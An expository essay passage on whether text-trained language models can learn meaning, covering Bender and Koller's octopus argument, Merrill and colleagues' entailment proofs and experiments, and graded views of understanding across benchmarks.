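Even a model that passed every check so far might, according to some researchers, understand nothing. Julian Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, traces the present form of this dispute to a blog post, a reply to it and a long Twitter discussion in 2018. The best-known statement of the sceptical side is by Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. (NLU is short for natural language understanding.)

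Bender and Koller define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between form and something outside language, above all what the speaker wants to achieve. To understand an expression is to recover that intention from it. They argue that a system that learns only by predicting text cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets, because it has access only to form.

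Their main illustration is an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. Two stranded English speakers, A and B, send each other messages along it. The octopus knows no English but is very good at statistics, and it learns to predict how B will reply to A. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place. Small talk goes well, because A supplies the meaning. When A describes a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus can only send something B used to say on similar occasions, such as "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the word "stick" with a stick.

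Bender and Koller's argument is narrower than its reputation suggests, because it applies only to systems trained purely to predict text. An entailment dataset also labels how two sentences are related, and they accept that a system trained on such labels might learn some aspects of meaning. They also accept that such a system could be described as finding instances of the relation without understanding the sentences. Today's chatbots have trained on people's ratings of their answers, and many on images as well, so the argument in its strict form does not cover them. Bender and Koller allow that such data can teach meaning to the extent that it reflects what speakers intend.

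They also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that if a system beats the agreement between human annotators, the task probably contains patterns unrelated to meaning. Systems had passed the human baseline on RTE by 2023, which by this rule is a reason to inspect RTE. The rule is useful but not decisive, because a fine-tuned system can also beat human agreement by learning how one dataset's annotators treated borderline cases.

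**A proof that entailment leaves traces in text.** Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, reply that text is more than form because people write it for a purpose. Someone who has said "I have two cats" will not then say "I don't have a cat", because that would be a contradiction. They also usually won't add "I have a cat", because it tells the listener nothing new. What people leave unsaid is therefore evidence about which sentences entail which others.

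The simplest version of their proof imagines speakers who pick at random from the sentences they believe, with stopping as one of the options. Write p(xy) for the probability that a text begins with sentence x followed by sentence y. Then x entails y exactly when

p(xy) = p(xx)

Suppose a speaker has no cat, one cat or two cats, each with probability 1/3, and can say "I have no cat", "I have a cat" or "I have two cats", or stop. A speaker with two cats has three true options, and the others have two each.

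| First sentence, then second | Probability |
|---|---|
| Two cats, then a cat | 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.037 |
| Two cats, then two cats | 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.037 |
| A cat, then two cats | 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.037 |
| A cat, then a cat | 1/3 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3) = 0.120 |

The first two probabilities are equal, so "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". The last two differ, so "I have a cat" does not entail "I have two cats". We can get both results without telling the system what a cat is.

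Real speakers do not choose at random, so the main theorem assumes speakers who weigh how much a sentence tells the listener against the effort of saying it. For them, x entails y exactly when

p(xy) / p(x, then stop) = p(yy) / p(y, then stop)

Both sides measure how likely a speaker is to add y, compared with stopping, when y adds no information. The proof relies on the strong assumptions that the model has learned the probabilities of texts perfectly and that speakers never gain anything by repeating what a listener already knows. It also uses the strict logical definition of entailment rather than the looser one behind RTE.

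Merrill and colleagues doubted that real models would meet the first assumption. Estimating the probabilities by counting sentences would take about as much text as GPT-3's training data for four-word sentences, and about ten million times as much for ten-word sentences. A language model can estimate the probability of a sentence it has never seen, but the formula needs the probability of somebody saying the same thing twice in a row. Such repetition is so rare in ordinary text that training does little to make the model's estimate accurate.

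Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tested the formula on models from GPT-2 to Llama 2, using RTE, MultiNLI, ANLI and another large entailment dataset. The score separated entailment from other pairs clearly better than chance, though far from perfectly. It worked better for models that were better at predicting text, and in one model they tracked, it improved during training. The models were given no entailment labels for this, so the result is evidence that learning to predict text also teaches a model something about entailment.

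But the direction was the opposite of what the theory predicted, since sentences entailed by the text before them tended to be more probable continuations. To find out why, the researchers searched books, news, reviews and other sources for sentences entailed by the five before them, and found that between 0.2% and 1.9% were. By their rough estimate, speakers who always avoided redundancy would produce at most one such sentence in 100,000. People repeat themselves for emphasis, and they sum up or draw conclusions at the end of an explanation. For pairs built around "and" and "or", the predicted direction worked better, and the researchers cannot fully explain why.

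Words shared between the premise and hypothesis may explain part of the result. Language models tend to expect words that have just appeared, and on MultiNLI a hypothesis made only of the premise's words is usually an entailment. Merrill and colleagues checked for accidental clues by comparing their results with a sentence-length baseline, which would not detect the effect of shared words. They also note a correction to the 2022 proof, acknowledging that the formula can wrongly count some rare, nearly contradictory pairs as entailments.

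Even a perfect score would not persuade Bender and Koller that a model understands language, because the two sides define "meaning" differently. The 2022 proof concerns relations between sentences. The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment could know that "This is a coconut" entails "This is a fruit" and still be unable to pick a coconut out of a pile. Merrill and colleagues say in 2024 that their test would establish that meaning can be learned from text if the ability to judge entailment captures meaning in full. Only someone who accepts that condition can treat a very good entailment test as a test of understanding.

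### Understanding as a matter of degree

Many researchers who build tests take neither side. They treat understanding as a matter of degree and look for it in a system's behaviour across many tasks. SuperGLUE does this crudely, by averaging its task scores into one number. Navigli's survey takes a more careful approach, using sense tests as a diagnostic tool. It recommends reporting separate results for rare senses, specialised domains and languages other than English, and adding tasks in which the text a model writes shows which sense it has assigned to a word. Bender and Koller similarly advise testing across a range of tasks, since a system that had captured meaning should do well on many of them.

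An advantage of this view is that evidence can change its verdict. In 2019, Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the problem of the bear and the sticks, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give sensible answers to such requests. Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. The newer answers count against that prediction to the extent that the systems learned from text, but no one can say exactly how much they did. If a defender of their position replied that only the reader gives the answers their sense, no answer could count as evidence either way.

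A weakness of the graded view is that the tests may not provide separate evidence. Two benchmarks that take their labels from WordNet share its divisions between word senses, and RTE and MultiNLI share a format and both reduce inference to a label. There is also no agreed way to weigh the tests. GPT-4o explains words very well but handles rare senses much less well, so how much it understands depends on which ability one cares about. For someone who wants a model to check summaries against their sources, the sensible test is a few hundred real summaries with errors that matter, marked by people who have read the sources.
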